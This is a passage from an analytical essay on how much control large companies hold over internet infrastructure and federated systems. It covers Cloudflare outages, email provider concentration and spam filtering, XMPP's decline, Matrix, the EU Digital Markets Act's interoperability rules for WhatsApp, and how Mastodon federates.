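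Cloudflare failed on 18 November after a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file its bot detection system uses. The software that handled customers' traffic crashed when it tried to load the larger file. X, ChatGPT, Spotify, the outage-tracking site Downdetector and many other services became partly or wholly unreachable for several hours. On 5 December, a Cloudflare change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw caused another failure, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

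All three failures began inside the companies' own systems, where spare machines running the same software didn't help. Nottingham suggests asking what prevents customers from using several providers at once. A simple website can do so fairly cheaply. An application built around Amazon's databases may need extensive rewriting, and its owner has to pay for the second provider even when nothing goes wrong. Many businesses may reasonably decide that an outage every year or two costs less. The cost to the public is harder to see in any one company's accounts, because the outages hit banks, messaging services and government sites at the same time.

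### Browsers and app stores

Browser makers decide which certificates their browsers accept and what websites can do. By StatCounter's estimate, Google's Chrome had about 70% of browser use in late 2025. Microsoft Edge, Opera and Brave are all based on Chromium, the open-source project that Google leads. Russia set up its own certificate authority in 2022, but the major browsers never accepted it, so it was useless for most visitors. Browser makers have similar power over tracking. Apple's Safari has blocked third-party cookies since 2020. Google promised in 2020 to remove them from Chrome but abandoned the plan in 2024, partly because advertisers and competition authorities objected that the change could strengthen Google's advertising business.

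App stores add another layer of control on phones. Apple opened its store in 2008, and in most countries people can install iPhone apps only through it. Android allows other sources, but most users rely on Google Play. Both companies have traditionally taken up to 30% of digital sales, and both can remove an app. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department asked it to. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, although Apple still reviews the apps and charges some developers fees.

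An app store can restrict access to a decentralised network if people reach it through an app. In January 2021 Google suspended Element, an app for the federated chat network Matrix, from Google Play for about a day because of abusive material on the network. The Matrix servers kept running and existing users could still log in, but nobody could install the app from Google Play during the suspension.

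## Email as a federated system run mostly by large providers

Email is one of the oldest federated systems, so it offers long-term evidence of whether control stays spread out. In 1982, Jon Postel specified the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which carries messages between providers, and mail servers still use a descendant of it. Anyone can still join, but Google and Microsoft now receive mail for a large share of the world's organisations.

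### The route of one message

Suppose Alice, at alice@example.org, writes to bob@example.net. Her mail program logs in to her provider's server and sends it the message. The server then looks up the MX ("mail exchanger") record for example.net in the Domain Name System (DNS), which names the server that accepts mail for that domain. The owner of example.net controls this record and can point it at their own server, a hosting company or Google. A domain may list several servers, each with a preference number, and senders try the lowest number first.

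Alice's server then connects to Bob's, usually switches to an encrypted connection, gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, and sends the text. Bob's server replies with a code. A code beginning with 2 means Bob's server has taken responsibility for the message. A code beginning with 4 means there is a temporary problem, so Alice's server keeps the message in a queue and tries again, often for several days. A code beginning with 5 is a permanent refusal, and Alice gets an error report. If the message is delivered, Bob reads it through his provider's web page or a mail program.

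Each server that handles the message adds a "Received" line to the top, so reading these lines from the bottom up shows the route, as CaptainDNS's *Understanding email headers* (2026) explains. The two providers have no contract and may never have exchanged a message before. They share only the protocol and the DNS.

### Spam and the value of a known sender

SMTP did not originally require senders to prove who they were. Until the late 1990s, servers commonly passed on mail for strangers by default, according to *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022). A spammer could send a million messages for almost nothing and put any name in the From line.

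Receivers could at least see the IP address of the machine connecting to them, which is hard to fake because the two computers have to exchange several messages. Receivers began to share blocklists of addresses that had sent spam. Large providers also scored addresses privately, based on factors such as how much mail an address sends and how often people mark that mail as spam.

Google needs a record of a server's past mail to score it. A server that sends a million messages a day provides plenty of evidence, but a family's server that sends twenty provides very little, so a filter may score it on mail from other addresses at the same hosting company. Suppose a cheap hosting company has 20 customers who each send 10,000 spam messages a day and 50 honest customers who each send 40 legitimate ones. Blocking all the company's addresses stops 200,000 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones a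 day. The recipient's provider may accept this because only about 1% of the blocked messages are legitimate, but the 50 honest customers can no longer reach anyone there. Spammers use Gmail too, but a provider that blocked all of Gmail would lose a great deal of mail that its own customers want.

Three later additions let receivers judge the sender's domain as well as the machine. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of example.org publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail, and Bob's server checks whether the connecting address is on it. SPF checks a return address that readers don't normally see, and the check often fails when somebody forwards a message through another server. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), Alice's server signs the message with a private key, and Bob's server verifies the signature with a public key from example.org's DNS records.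 The signature survives forwarding but can break if, for example, a mailing list adds a footer.

DMARC, the third addition, connects these checks to the From line that Bob sees. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for the same domain as its From address. The domain's owner also publishes a policy, in which they ask receivers to deliver failed messages anyway, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

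None of this proves that anyone wants the message, and a spammer can buy a domain and set up all three. But it lets a good reputation attach to a domain, so the owner can keep it when moving to a new server, which ought to help small senders.

Domains were slow to adopt email authentication while it was optional. In a 2021 survey of about two million domains, which Holzbauer and colleagues cite, half had SPF and only 11% had DMARC. Google and Yahoo then required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC from February 2024. Google defines bulk senders as those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. It also requires them to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and let people leave marketing lists with one click. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail services in May 2025, with the same 5,000-message threshold.

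A family or small firm sends far too little mail to count as a bulk sender, and the rules probably reduce fraud. But they also show how much power the largest receivers have. Standards bodies had published these mechanisms years earlier but could not make anyone use them, whereas three companies could by threatening to refuse mail.

### How much mail Google and Microsoft receive

MX records are public, so researchers can count which companies receive mail for which domains, but the server names in the records can mislead. For example, gsipartners.com listed mailhost.gsipartners.com, a server that belonged to Google. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) therefore also examined the greeting each server sent and its encryption certificate. They checked the results by hand on six samples of 200 domains. This method was right for at least 97% of domains in every sample,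 while MX records alone were right for only 40% in the hardest one.

Liu and colleagues followed 93,538 popular domains from June 2017 to June 2021. The share using Google for email rose from 26.2% to 28.5%, and the share using Microsoft rose from 7.9% to 10.8%. The share running their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, and more than a quarter of those that switched went to Google or Microsoft. In a random sample of 580,537 .com domains, most of them small, the largest provider was GoDaddy, which sells domain names and web hosting and handled email for 29% of the sample. Only 0.3% ran their own mail server.

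Newer counts suggest that the shift has continued. Artem Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, the research site of Europe's internet address registry, looked at domains in the top million that publish MX records. In 2016, 44.6% of them ran their own mail server, but by 18 July 2026 only 22.4% did. Google received mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider, the filtering company Proofpoint, had 1.9%. Liu and colleagues found a much lower share running their own server in 2021, presumably because the two studies classify servers differently, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact level.

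Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) scanned the mail servers of popular domains in August and September 2026 for *They Will See Johnny's Message*, a study of encryption. They included only domains whose servers accepted encrypted connections in all three scans, which may partly explain why the large providers' shares are higher than in DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026*. The DNS Archive report covers 30.3 million domains, including many small ones. It lists GoDaddy's resold version of Microsoft 365 separately, at 4.5%, so Microsoft's total share is probably about 14%.

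| Domains counted | Date | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93,538 popular domains | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| 580,537 random .com domains | June 2021 | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| Top million, those with MX records | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| 508,116 popular domains with working encryption | Aug–Sept 2026 | about 29% | 20–22% |
| 30.3 million domains of all kinds | 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% |

Berezin's shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of roughly 800, which is not especially concentrated and is well below the average of 1,429 for web hosting in the 150-country study. These studies count each domain once, however many people use it, so gmail.com, with well over a billion users, has the same weight as a bakery's domain. Personal email is almost certainly more concentrated. MX records also do not always identify the company that stores the mail. Zoom's domain, for example, sends incoming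 messages to Proofpoint for filtering, but Park and colleagues infer that Google holds the mailboxes.

Universities are a useful comparison because they ran mail servers long before Gmail existed and many still have the staff to do it. *Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2021) used an archive of DNS lookups to follow universities' MX records from January 2015 to June 2021. In the United States, five companies handled incoming mail for 204 of 260 research universities (78%). The share using a cloud mail provider was 68% in Britain and 53% in the Netherlands, but only 8% in France and 2% in Germany.

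Spam is a problem in all these countries, so spam and economies of scale cannot be the whole explanation. Fiebig and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how universities are run and how much they value their independence. Government can also influence a university's choice of provider. When Eindhoven University of Technology moved to Microsoft, it cited a letter in which the Dutch justice ministry told parliament that negotiations with the company had resolved earlier privacy concerns.

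### Getting mail accepted

Someone who runs a small mail server has to keep it up to date and persuade other servers to accept its mail. Holzbauer and colleagues studied the first problem. They counted 481 technical documents about email in the main internet standards series, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. To see how well providers kept up, they asked volunteers to send one message to eleven addresses, each with a different technical setup. One address, for instance, accepted only encrypted connections, so if a message reached the ordinary address but not that one, the sender's provider did not support encryption.

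The volunteers sent 4,660 usable messages through 436 providers, most of them small. Holzbauer and colleagues also opened accounts at 13 of the largest providers for comparison. The small providers often did as well or better. About 44% of the small providers could deliver over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, compared with 5 of the 13 large ones. About 59% rejected forged DNS records, compared with 4 of the 13. However, only 90% of the small providers supported encryption, while all of the large ones did.

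Many of the volunteers came from network engineers' mailing lists and a Reddit forum for self-hosting, so they were probably more skilled than the average small operator. Holzbauer and colleagues argue that small operators need disproportionate effort to manage these features. But they deliberately left out SPF, DKIM and DMARC and did not test whether large providers reject mail from small servers.

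Much of the evidence on rejection is anecdotal. Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, describes giving up a home server dating from 1999 and calls email an oligopoly in which nobody can now create a "first-class node". Fenollosa did not want to abolish spam filters. A summary on the discussion site MetaFilter, *email [deprecated]* (2022), lists more modest proposals, including temporary rather than permanent penalties, an end to blocking whole address ranges, and a way for legitimate servers to appeal.

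In *Why can't I host my own email?*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, commenters also describe blocks on whole ranges of cheap hosting. One says that a hosting company closed port 25, which servers use to exchange mail, to new customers for at least a month. Another missed an interview because Microsoft marked a Virginia Tech professor's message as spam, so even a large university's domain does not guarantee delivery. These accounts are believable, but they can't be used to work out a rejection rate, because people whose mail arrives have little reason to post about it.

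Large email providers have more power over small ones than the reverse. Suppose 40% of the messages from a small provider's customers go to Gmail. If Google blocks the provider, those customers will soon leave, while Gmail's users lose a tiny fraction of their incoming mail and may never notice. Nottingham makes the same point and adds that the small operator has little recourse. It can send its mail through a company whose servers already have a good reputation, but then it depends on that company.

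### Changing provider and keeping the address

The MX record gives anyone who owns a domain a good way to leave their email provider. If example.org moves from Google to a smaller provider, its administrator copies the old messages across, changes a few DNS records, and waits for other servers to pick up the change, usually within a day or two. Alice keeps her address, and Bob doesn't have to do anything.

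Organisations do switch email providers. In 2018, for example, Utrecht University decided to move its students from Gmail to Microsoft, and to move staff who used the university's own server to Microsoft as well. A customer moving between the two largest companies doesn't reduce their combined share, but the possibility of losing customers gives each company a reason to keep its prices and service competitive.

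Most individuals have much less protection, because they use an address at a domain their provider owns. A dissatisfied Gmail user can move and still write to everyone, as Masnick says, but Google keeps the gmail.com address. The user has to tell every friend, bank and shop about the new one, and can forward mail only while the old account exists. A personal domain solves this for perhaps $10 to $20 a year. The owner has to keep renewing it, since whoever registers a lapsed domain can receive mail meant for its previous owner. Holzbauer and colleagues re-registered 50 expired domains to collect spam, and about a quarter of them still received mail meant for their previous owners several times a week.

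New providers can also enter the market without persuading their users' contacts to switch. Gmail did so in 2004, when Yahoo and Hotmail were well established, and Proton Mail in 2014, with a service built around privacy. The basic software is free. Park and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of mail servers ran one of two open-source programs, Exim or Postfix.

Small providers can also be ahead technically. Park and colleagues tested whether eight providers sent mail using quantum-resistant encryption, which protects against someone recording messages today and decrypting them later with a quantum computer. Only Migadu and Namecheap did. Google accepted such connections but did not offer them when sending.

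### What a large provider can still see and stop

Email has avoided the kind of closure that Twitter's developers experienced. No company can shut down every other provider or charge all of them for access to the network. Failures also tend to affect only one provider. When Google's services went down on 14 December 2020, mail between other providers kept moving, and servers trying to reach Gmail could queue messages to retry later. The next day, however, a fault made Gmail permanently reject messages to some of its users, as though their addresses did not exist. Senders got error reports, and their servers did not try again.

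Email has done much less to prevent observation. Encrypted connections protect a message between servers, but the provider at each end can normally read it. People can encrypt the message itself, but few do. Park and colleagues cite a study of one university in which only about 5% of users had ever used either of the two main systems for this, and 0.06% of emails were encrypted. Choosing a different provider gives only limited protection, because the other person's provider also has a copy. The researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own server, calculated in 2014 that Google had delivered 57% of the emails he had replied to the year before.

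Reliance on a few large providers also extends the reach of their home country's law. Liu and colleagues found that 65% of the popular Brazilian domains they studied used Google or Microsoft. US law can compel both companies to hand over messages, even if the customer and the data are abroad. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him, and had moved to Proton Mail. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Because email is an open protocol, Khan could still write to everyone after switching providers, but the protocol could not stop his old provider from closing the account.

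Concentration also means that a few companies' engineering decisions can improve or weaken security for many domains. Google accounts for about 87% of the domains that can receive mail over quantum-resistant connections, and most of their owners probably did nothing to enable this. Park and colleagues found no such support on Microsoft's servers, which handle mail for more than 100,000 of the domains they studied, including nist.gov, the domain of the US agency that standardised the encryption method.

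## Messaging from XMPP to the EU's rules for WhatsApp

In 1999, people with accounts on ICQ, Yahoo or Microsoft's MSN Messenger could not write to friends on the other two. That year open-source programmers began work on Jabber, a chat system that worked like email: anyone could run a server, and its users could message people on any other server. The IETF published Jabber's protocol as a standard in 2004 under the name Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP). Several large companies built chat services on XMPP, but the largest services either never let their users message people on other servers or later stopped allowing it. Most people now chat through networks that are each controlled by a single company, and the European Union has begun to make WhatsApp, the biggest of these, connect to others.

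### How XMPP servers connect

An XMPP address looks like an email address, and a message travels in much the same way, from the sender's server to the recipient's. The main difference is that each person's app keeps a connection to its server open, so messages arrive at once. Servers also exchange "presence", the notices that show whether a contact is online. To guard against forgery, early servers that received a connection in example.org's name would contact example.org separately to confirm it. Servers now mostly rely on encryption certificates.

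XMPP's core is deliberately small. Group chat, file transfer, video calls and most other features are optional extensions, and each developer decides which ones to support.

The XMPP Standards Foundation's *Detailed technical briefing* (2025) explains that an operator handles its own users and outside servers through separate connections. The operator can block a server that sends spam, or block all outside traffic in an emergency while its own users go on chatting. The foundation, which maintains XMPP's extensions, presents this as a safety feature. The same separation also lets a large operator leave the federation without interrupting its own service.

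### Did Google kill XMPP?

Google launched Google Talk in August 2005, let it exchange messages with other XMPP servers in January 2006, and built it into Gmail a few weeks later. It was a small competitor at the time. The measurement company comScore (2006) found that 61% of the world's instant messaging users used MSN Messenger that February. Nielsen estimated that Google Talk's audience rose from 904,000 in August 2006 to 2.25 million the following June (Fortt, 2007, *Instant messaging upstarts growing fast, and on new platforms*). That audience was still far larger than those of the independent XMPP servers. Jabber.org, which opened in 1999, had about 17,000 users logged in at a time in 2012.

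*How to Kill a Decentralised Network (such as the Fediverse)*, by the engineer Ploum (2023), is the best-known account of what followed. Google's software was closed and did not support the whole standard, and messages between Google and other servers sometimes failed for hours or days. Developers of other XMPP apps held back features, such as profile pictures, that did not work with Google Talk. Most of newcomers' contacts were on Google, and chatting with them worked worse from other apps than from Google's own. In 2013 Google stopped federating, and people on other servers lost most of their contacts. Ploum had to open a Google account to keep in touch with friends.

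Google cut off XMPP gradually. In May 2013 it announced Hangouts, a replacement for Google Talk that could not exchange messages with other companies' servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that Google did not warn its users, whose contacts on other servers would not appear. People could still log in to Google with an outside XMPP app, as a Google employee confirmed in a comment quoted in Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013).

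People who stayed on the old Google Talk could still reach other servers, according to a commenter on the Linux news site LWN in *XMPP switches on mandatory encryption* (2014), but outsiders could not tell whether a Gmail address was using Talk or Hangouts. Many XMPP operators had just begun to refuse unencrypted connections between servers. Google's servers did not support encrypted ones, so the other operators cut many of the remaining links to Google. A post on XMPP's own website, *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (2015), reported that Google Talk still connected to some services. Google's *Updates in G Suite to streamline Hangouts and Gmail* (2017) gave 26 June 2017 as the final date for these connections.

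The technology blogger John Gruber (2023) doubts that XMPP would matter today, whatever Google had done. Gruber argues that instant messaging itself died because it reached people only while they were logged in. That slightly overstates the limitation, since XMPP servers could store messages for people who were away. But the move to smartphones did hurt XMPP. Phones often lose their connections and shut down apps to save power, so developers had to write extensions that resume interrupted sessions and wake sleeping apps.

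WhatsApp, which launched in 2009, used phone numbers as addresses and found a new user's contacts in the phone's address book. According to the XMPP Standards Foundation, it started from open-source XMPP server software and a modified version of the protocol, but only its own app could connect. For some years, Facebook let people use its chat service through outside XMPP apps, though the service didn't connect to other servers, and it removed that option in 2015. XMPP technology evidently worked for one of the world's largest chat services when a single company controlled all the software.

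Google probably hurt XMPP without killing it. Most people who chatted online used closed networks before Google joined the federation, and they moved to other closed networks when they bought smartphones. Ploum thinks XMPP would have grown more slowly and perhaps more healthily without Google, but accepts that nobody can know.

A federation is probably safer when even the largest operator's customers need to reach people on other services. Google Talk's users mostly chatted with one another, according to Ploum, so Google lost little by leaving the XMPP federation. But if Gmail stopped exchanging mail with other providers, its users would lose email contact with their banks, shops and employers.

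### The case for a central service

*The ecosystem is moving* became the standard argument against federated messaging. Its author, Moxie Marlinspike, led the development of Signal, a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants' devices can read the messages. Signal's protocols would work on a federated network, but Marlinspike (2016) had come to believe that nobody could build a competitive federated messenger.

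The argument is that federated systems change more slowly than centralised ones. A company that runs the only server and app can add a feature with one update. In a federation, developers have to agree on a specification, and then many separate operators and app makers have to adopt it. Marlinspike thought that email, IRC and XMPP had all stopped developing in the late 1990s for this reason. WhatsApp used a software update to give more than a billion people end-to-end encryption with Signal's protocol, while email still lacked it.

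Uneven support is a particular problem in chat because one person's old app affects everyone who writes to them. Suppose 80% of users have an app that supports video messages. Two randomly chosen users can exchange them 64% of the time. In a group of ten, all the apps will support them only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). People cannot rely on a feature that works so rarely, so developers have less reason to add it.

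Marlinspike also doubted that federation does much for privacy. Like Benjamin Mako Hill, he ran his own mail server and found that Google still had his metadata, the record of who writes to whom and when. He thought phone numbers had made it easier to switch messaging services than to change an email address, because people keep their contacts in their own address books. If a central service publishes its software, as Signal does, people who dislike its decisions can also use that software to start another service.

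Signal's later record supports his point about speed. In 2018 it began hiding the sender of many messages from its own servers, and in 2023 it added quantum-resistant encryption, well ahead of most email providers.

He seems to have been too optimistic about switching. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in January 2021, tens of millions of people installed Signal or Telegram, but WhatsApp still grew from two billion users in 2020 to more than three billion in 2025. Adding a second app is easy, but people rarely delete the one their family and colleagues use. Anyone who copies Signal's software also starts with no users. A central service without advertising also needs other funding. Signal, which a non-profit runs largely on donations, estimated in 2023 that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025.

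Daniel Gultsch, who develops the XMPP app Conversations, replied in *An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* that XMPP had changed a lot but the apps had not kept up. Volunteers wrote most of them in their spare time, whereas Slack had a company behind it. Gultsch thought Conversations was better than most XMPP apps simply because he could work on it full time. The XMPP Standards Foundation publishes a list of recommended extensions about once a year so that apps support the same ones. This helps developers choose, but the foundation cannot pay them or make anyone upgrade.

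Gultsch's other example was the web. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once held over 90% of the browser market, but HTML kept improving afterwards, and three major browser makers later shared the market more or less equally. The example is weaker now that Chrome has about 70%. HTTP has had two new versions since 2015. Both grew out of experiments by Google, which could test them between its own browser and websites. Email authentication also spread faster once Google, Yahoo and Microsoft demanded it. Open protocols can change, but a few large operators often have to push the change through.

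### Matrix

An XMPP group chat is normally hosted on one server and stops working if that server fails. In Matrix, a federated chat protocol that began in 2014, every server with a member in the group keeps a copy of the conversation. Each message includes references to the messages before it, which servers use to merge their copies after a lost connection. The group can therefore keep working if any one server fails, but servers need more storage and computing power, and each of them holds metadata about the group.

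In *On privacy versus freedom*, Matthew Hodgson (2020) replied to Marlinspike on behalf of the Matrix project and conceded several drawbacks. His team had previously built a centralised messaging system, and matching its features with Matrix took about six times as long. New features required a public specification and a gradual transition. About 35% of the visible network's active users were on one server, matrix.org, so the HHI was at least 1,225. Anyone could also release a poor or insecure app for the network.

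Hodgson argued that these drawbacks were worth accepting because people could choose their server, the country it is in and their app, and still talk to everyone else. Someone who stops trusting a closed service has to persuade all their friends to install another. Hodgson also said Signal was probably the most valuable single target for attack on the internet. *Concealing for Freedom*, a study of encrypted messaging by Ksenia Ermoshina and Francesca Musiani, treats federation as a way to resist censorship, because a government has to find and block more servers.

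The Matrix project hoped to let people move their accounts between servers, and eventually to run a server inside each user's app, so that it could turn matrix.org off. It has not achieved this, and its developers still describe portable accounts as something they want to add. A user can open an account on another server and write to the same people, but under a new address, much like someone who leaves Gmail. In September 2025, the operators of matrix.org, the largest server, had to restore its database from a backup after a failure. The security engineer Alec Muffett posted the news with the comment that "decentralised" does not mean "distributed". The failure cut off matrix.org's users, while people on other servers could carry on.

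Matrix has been short of money since 2023. Its developers had started a faster server program, Dendrite, but had too few staff to maintain it properly alongside the original. They put most of their effort into what paying customers wanted, especially large servers for governments. The non-profit foundation that maintains the specification acknowledged in *Dispelling myths* (2025) that it was still some way from full independence and financial sustainability. Free servers also face growing legal costs. Matrix.org must find a way to check users' ages in some countries, and one option is to charge them for an account by credit card.

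Governments have become some of Matrix's most important users. French civil servants use Tchap, the German armed forces use BwMessenger, and Germany's health system has a messaging standard based on Matrix. A government can run these services on its own machines, inspect the software and change suppliers. It also avoids the risk that a foreign company will close an official's account, as happened with the email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. But governments usually limit who can connect to these systems. The systems have given institutions more control over their messaging but have done little to move the general public away from WhatsApp.

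### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, leaves people on the service they already use and requires that service to connect to its rivals. The law applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission designates as controlling an important route between businesses and users. The usual test includes at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either a stock market value of €75 billion or annual EU revenue of €7.5 billion. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches.

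Article 7 covers messaging. The Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023, but decided in February 2024 not to designate Apple's iMessage. A rival has to ask for a connection, and the gatekeeper then has three months to provide one free of charge. The law phases in the functions it covers:

| From | What a rival can request |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people |
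| September 2025 | The same functions in group chats |
| September 2027 | Voice and video calls, for two people and for groups |

The connection must preserve the gatekeeper's level of security, including end-to-end encryption if the gatekeeper offers it to its own users. The companies may exchange only the personal data they strictly need, and users on both sides can choose whether to take part. The gatekeeper may also take necessary and proportionate measures against outside apps that threaten security or privacy.

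### How an outside app connects to WhatsApp

Encryption makes connecting two messaging apps harder than connecting two email providers. If the apps encrypt messages in different ways, a program between them can translate only by decrypting and re-encrypting each message, which lets whoever runs the program read everything. The two apps therefore need compatible encryption. Meta said in March 2024 that it preferred outside apps to use the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp already used, but would consider another protocol if its developer could show that it was equally secure.

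The outside company first signs an agreement with Meta. When one of its users turns the feature on, the app registers with WhatsApp's servers, supplying public keys and cryptographic proof from its company that the user controls the name they claim. A WhatsApp user's phone fetches these keys, combines them with its own to calculate a shared secret, and uses that secret to encrypt a message. WhatsApp's server passes the message on without being able to read it, and the recipient's app calculates the same secret and decrypts the message. Photos and videos from the outside app stay encrypted on its company's server, and WhatsApp downloads them from there.

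In this design the outside app connects to Meta's servers much as WhatsApp's own app does. The XMPP Standards Foundation, which wants Meta to use XMPP, objects that this isn't federation. Outside users need an identity in Meta's system, and Meta can collect metadata about them even if they never chose to use its services. Companies also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the technical details, which keeps out open-source developers and non-profits. If every service offered its own interface, connecting ten services to one another would take 45 links, whereas with a shared protocol each service would only have to support that protocol.

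The foundation also warns that whoever controls an interface can restrict it or start charging for it, as Twitter did. That risk is smaller with WhatsApp because the law requires Meta to provide access for free. Concerns about the confidentiality and cost of separate links are harder to dismiss, especially for small developers.

Meta's main argument against open federation is that it has to protect users from spam, abuse and attacks. The foundation replies that XMPP servers can monitor and block one another, and points out that Meta supports federation on Threads, its newer social network. However, Meta has a fair point that encryption protects a message only on its way to the other app, and that Meta cannot check what that app does with the message after decrypting it. Meta also cannot control whether a recipient takes a screenshot, but a careless or dishonest app could leak far more conversations.

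### BirdyChat, Haiket and the first group chats

In November 2025, Meta opened WhatsApp's one-to-one chats to two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Group chats followed on 4 December 2026 with one partner, Balsio, the renamed BirdyChat. Stan (2026) reports in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that an outside app must serve people in the EU, use end-to-end encryption and complete Meta's approval process. WhatsApp users must opt in to third-party chats, can later opt out, and can choose who may add them to groups that include users of other apps.

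Group chats arrived about 15 months after the date in the law. Meta had said they would follow once its partners were ready, and the law requires them only if a rival asks, so the delay does not in itself show that Meta broke the rules. Meta expects its other partners to add group chats soon. Stan still sees the rollout as a sign of how slowly the messaging rules are producing real choice, since Meta has named only two partners and neither is a major rival. There seem to be no public figures for how many people have turned the feature on.

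Small apps benefit much less because WhatsApp users have to opt in to third-party chats. If 5% of them do, a Balsio user with 100 friends on WhatsApp can expect to reach about five of those friends. The others may have nothing against Balsio but never open the settings page. The default probably matters as much here as it did in the search experiment. Turning the feature on for everyone would make outside apps much more useful, but would also expose people to messages from services they had never heard of.

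Larger rivals have been reluctant to join. Signal and the Swiss app Threema said in 2024 that they would not connect to WhatsApp because this would weaken the privacy they offer. Matrix's developers had tested a connection by then, but Matrix is not among the partners Meta has named. Users also have less to gain from a connection than in the earlier network-effect example, where each person used only one service, because most people who want Signal can install it for free beside WhatsApp. A connection would mainly help people who want to avoid Meta's app, but Meta's design would still require them to register with Meta's servers.

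### Social networks and AI assistants

The DMA also required the Commission to consider by May 2026 whether to extend the messaging duty to social networks. The Commission decided against extending it. Writing for the EFF, Gullo (2026) criticised that decision in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up*, arguing that links between networks such as Facebook and TikTok would give people more privacy and flexibility. Social networks are harder to connect than chat services, though, because a post, unlike a private message with a known recipient, may reach thousands of people, attract replies on several services and break the rules of some of them. The companies would have to decide who removes such a post and whether a deletion on one service applies to the rest.

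The Commission moved faster over AI. Meta had changed the terms of WhatsApp Business, the paid service companies use to talk to customers, and the new terms shut out rival AI assistants. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days while an investigation continued. It cited the risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition", according to Stan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (2026). Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free.

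This order came under the EU's general competition rules, not Article 7, which covers only messages between people. It suggests that an interim competition order can open a service faster than a phased duty under the DMA, at least when it restores access that already existed. Meta's complaint is partly reasonable, because some of the companies that benefit are already well established. But WhatsApp has so many users that Meta could give its own assistant a large advantage by excluding rivals, and this would hurt a small AI company more than OpenAI.

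### Enforcement and delayed features

The Commission issued its first fines under the DMA in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making people choose between paying and accepting the use of their personal data for advertising. The companies have also challenged the law's reach in court. Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reported that Apple lost a case in July 2026 over the DMA's application to the iPhone's operating system and App Store. An EU court also upheld Messenger's gatekeeper status.

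BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, thinks the companies still do too little. Its *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) summarises the evidence about six gatekeepers that it gave the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026. BEUC accuses most of them of designing menus and prompts that discourage people from choosing alternatives, and several of stalling on the rules that most affect their income. Its examples include Meta's requests for consent to use personal data and Apple's limits on interoperability and other app stores. These are an advocacy group's allegations, and the Commission has to decide whether they amount to breaches.

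Apple makes the opposite complaint, that the rules harm users. It has withheld some features from the EU, including controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and said that having to open them to competitors would put people's security and data at risk. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) argues that a delay to Apple's new AI version of Siri made the law an issue for ordinary consumers, and asks what measurable benefits they have had in return. Some smaller browser makers did report more iPhone users in the EU after Apple had to show people a list of browsers in 2024, though they had few to begin with.

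It is difficult to tell how much of the delay the law makes necessary. Opening a feature safely takes engineering work, and a company may reasonably launch first where that work is not required. But Apple also gains if European customers blame the Commission for missing features, and outsiders cannot easily check Apple's estimates of the risk.

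## Mastodon and the fediverse

Mastodon, which the programmer Eugen Rochko released in 2016, is free software for running a social network much like Twitter. Anyone can install it on a server and let people open accounts there. Mastodon servers exchange posts with one another and with servers that run other programs, such as Pixelfed for photographs and PeerTube for video, in a network called the fediverse. Its main protocol is ActivityPub, which the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, recommended in January 2018. Control of the fediverse is still spread over many servers, though less evenly than its supporters hoped. The fediverse has been much less successful at taking users from the big platforms.

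### Following one post

Suppose Alice has an account on example.org and Bob has one on example.net. When Bob follows Alice, his server sends hers a request, and her server adds him to her list of followers. When Alice publishes a post, her server puts it in her "outbox" and sends a copy to the "inbox" of each server where she has followers. If 500 people on example.net follow her, one copy can serve all of them. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (Xavier, 2024) describes the design as "JSON over email". JSON is the text format the servers use.

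Alice's server signs each delivery, much as email servers do with DKIM. Bob's server checks the signature with a public key from example.org, stores the post and shows it to Bob. If Bob replies, his server sends the reply to Alice's server and to the servers where he has followers. Carol, on a third server, may see Alice's post but not Bob's reply.

A Mastodon server holds only its own users' posts and those brought in by their follows and conversations. Someone who joins a small server may find little to read, and no server can search the whole network. Bluesky's designers avoided these problems by collecting everybody's posts in one place.

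### Changing server

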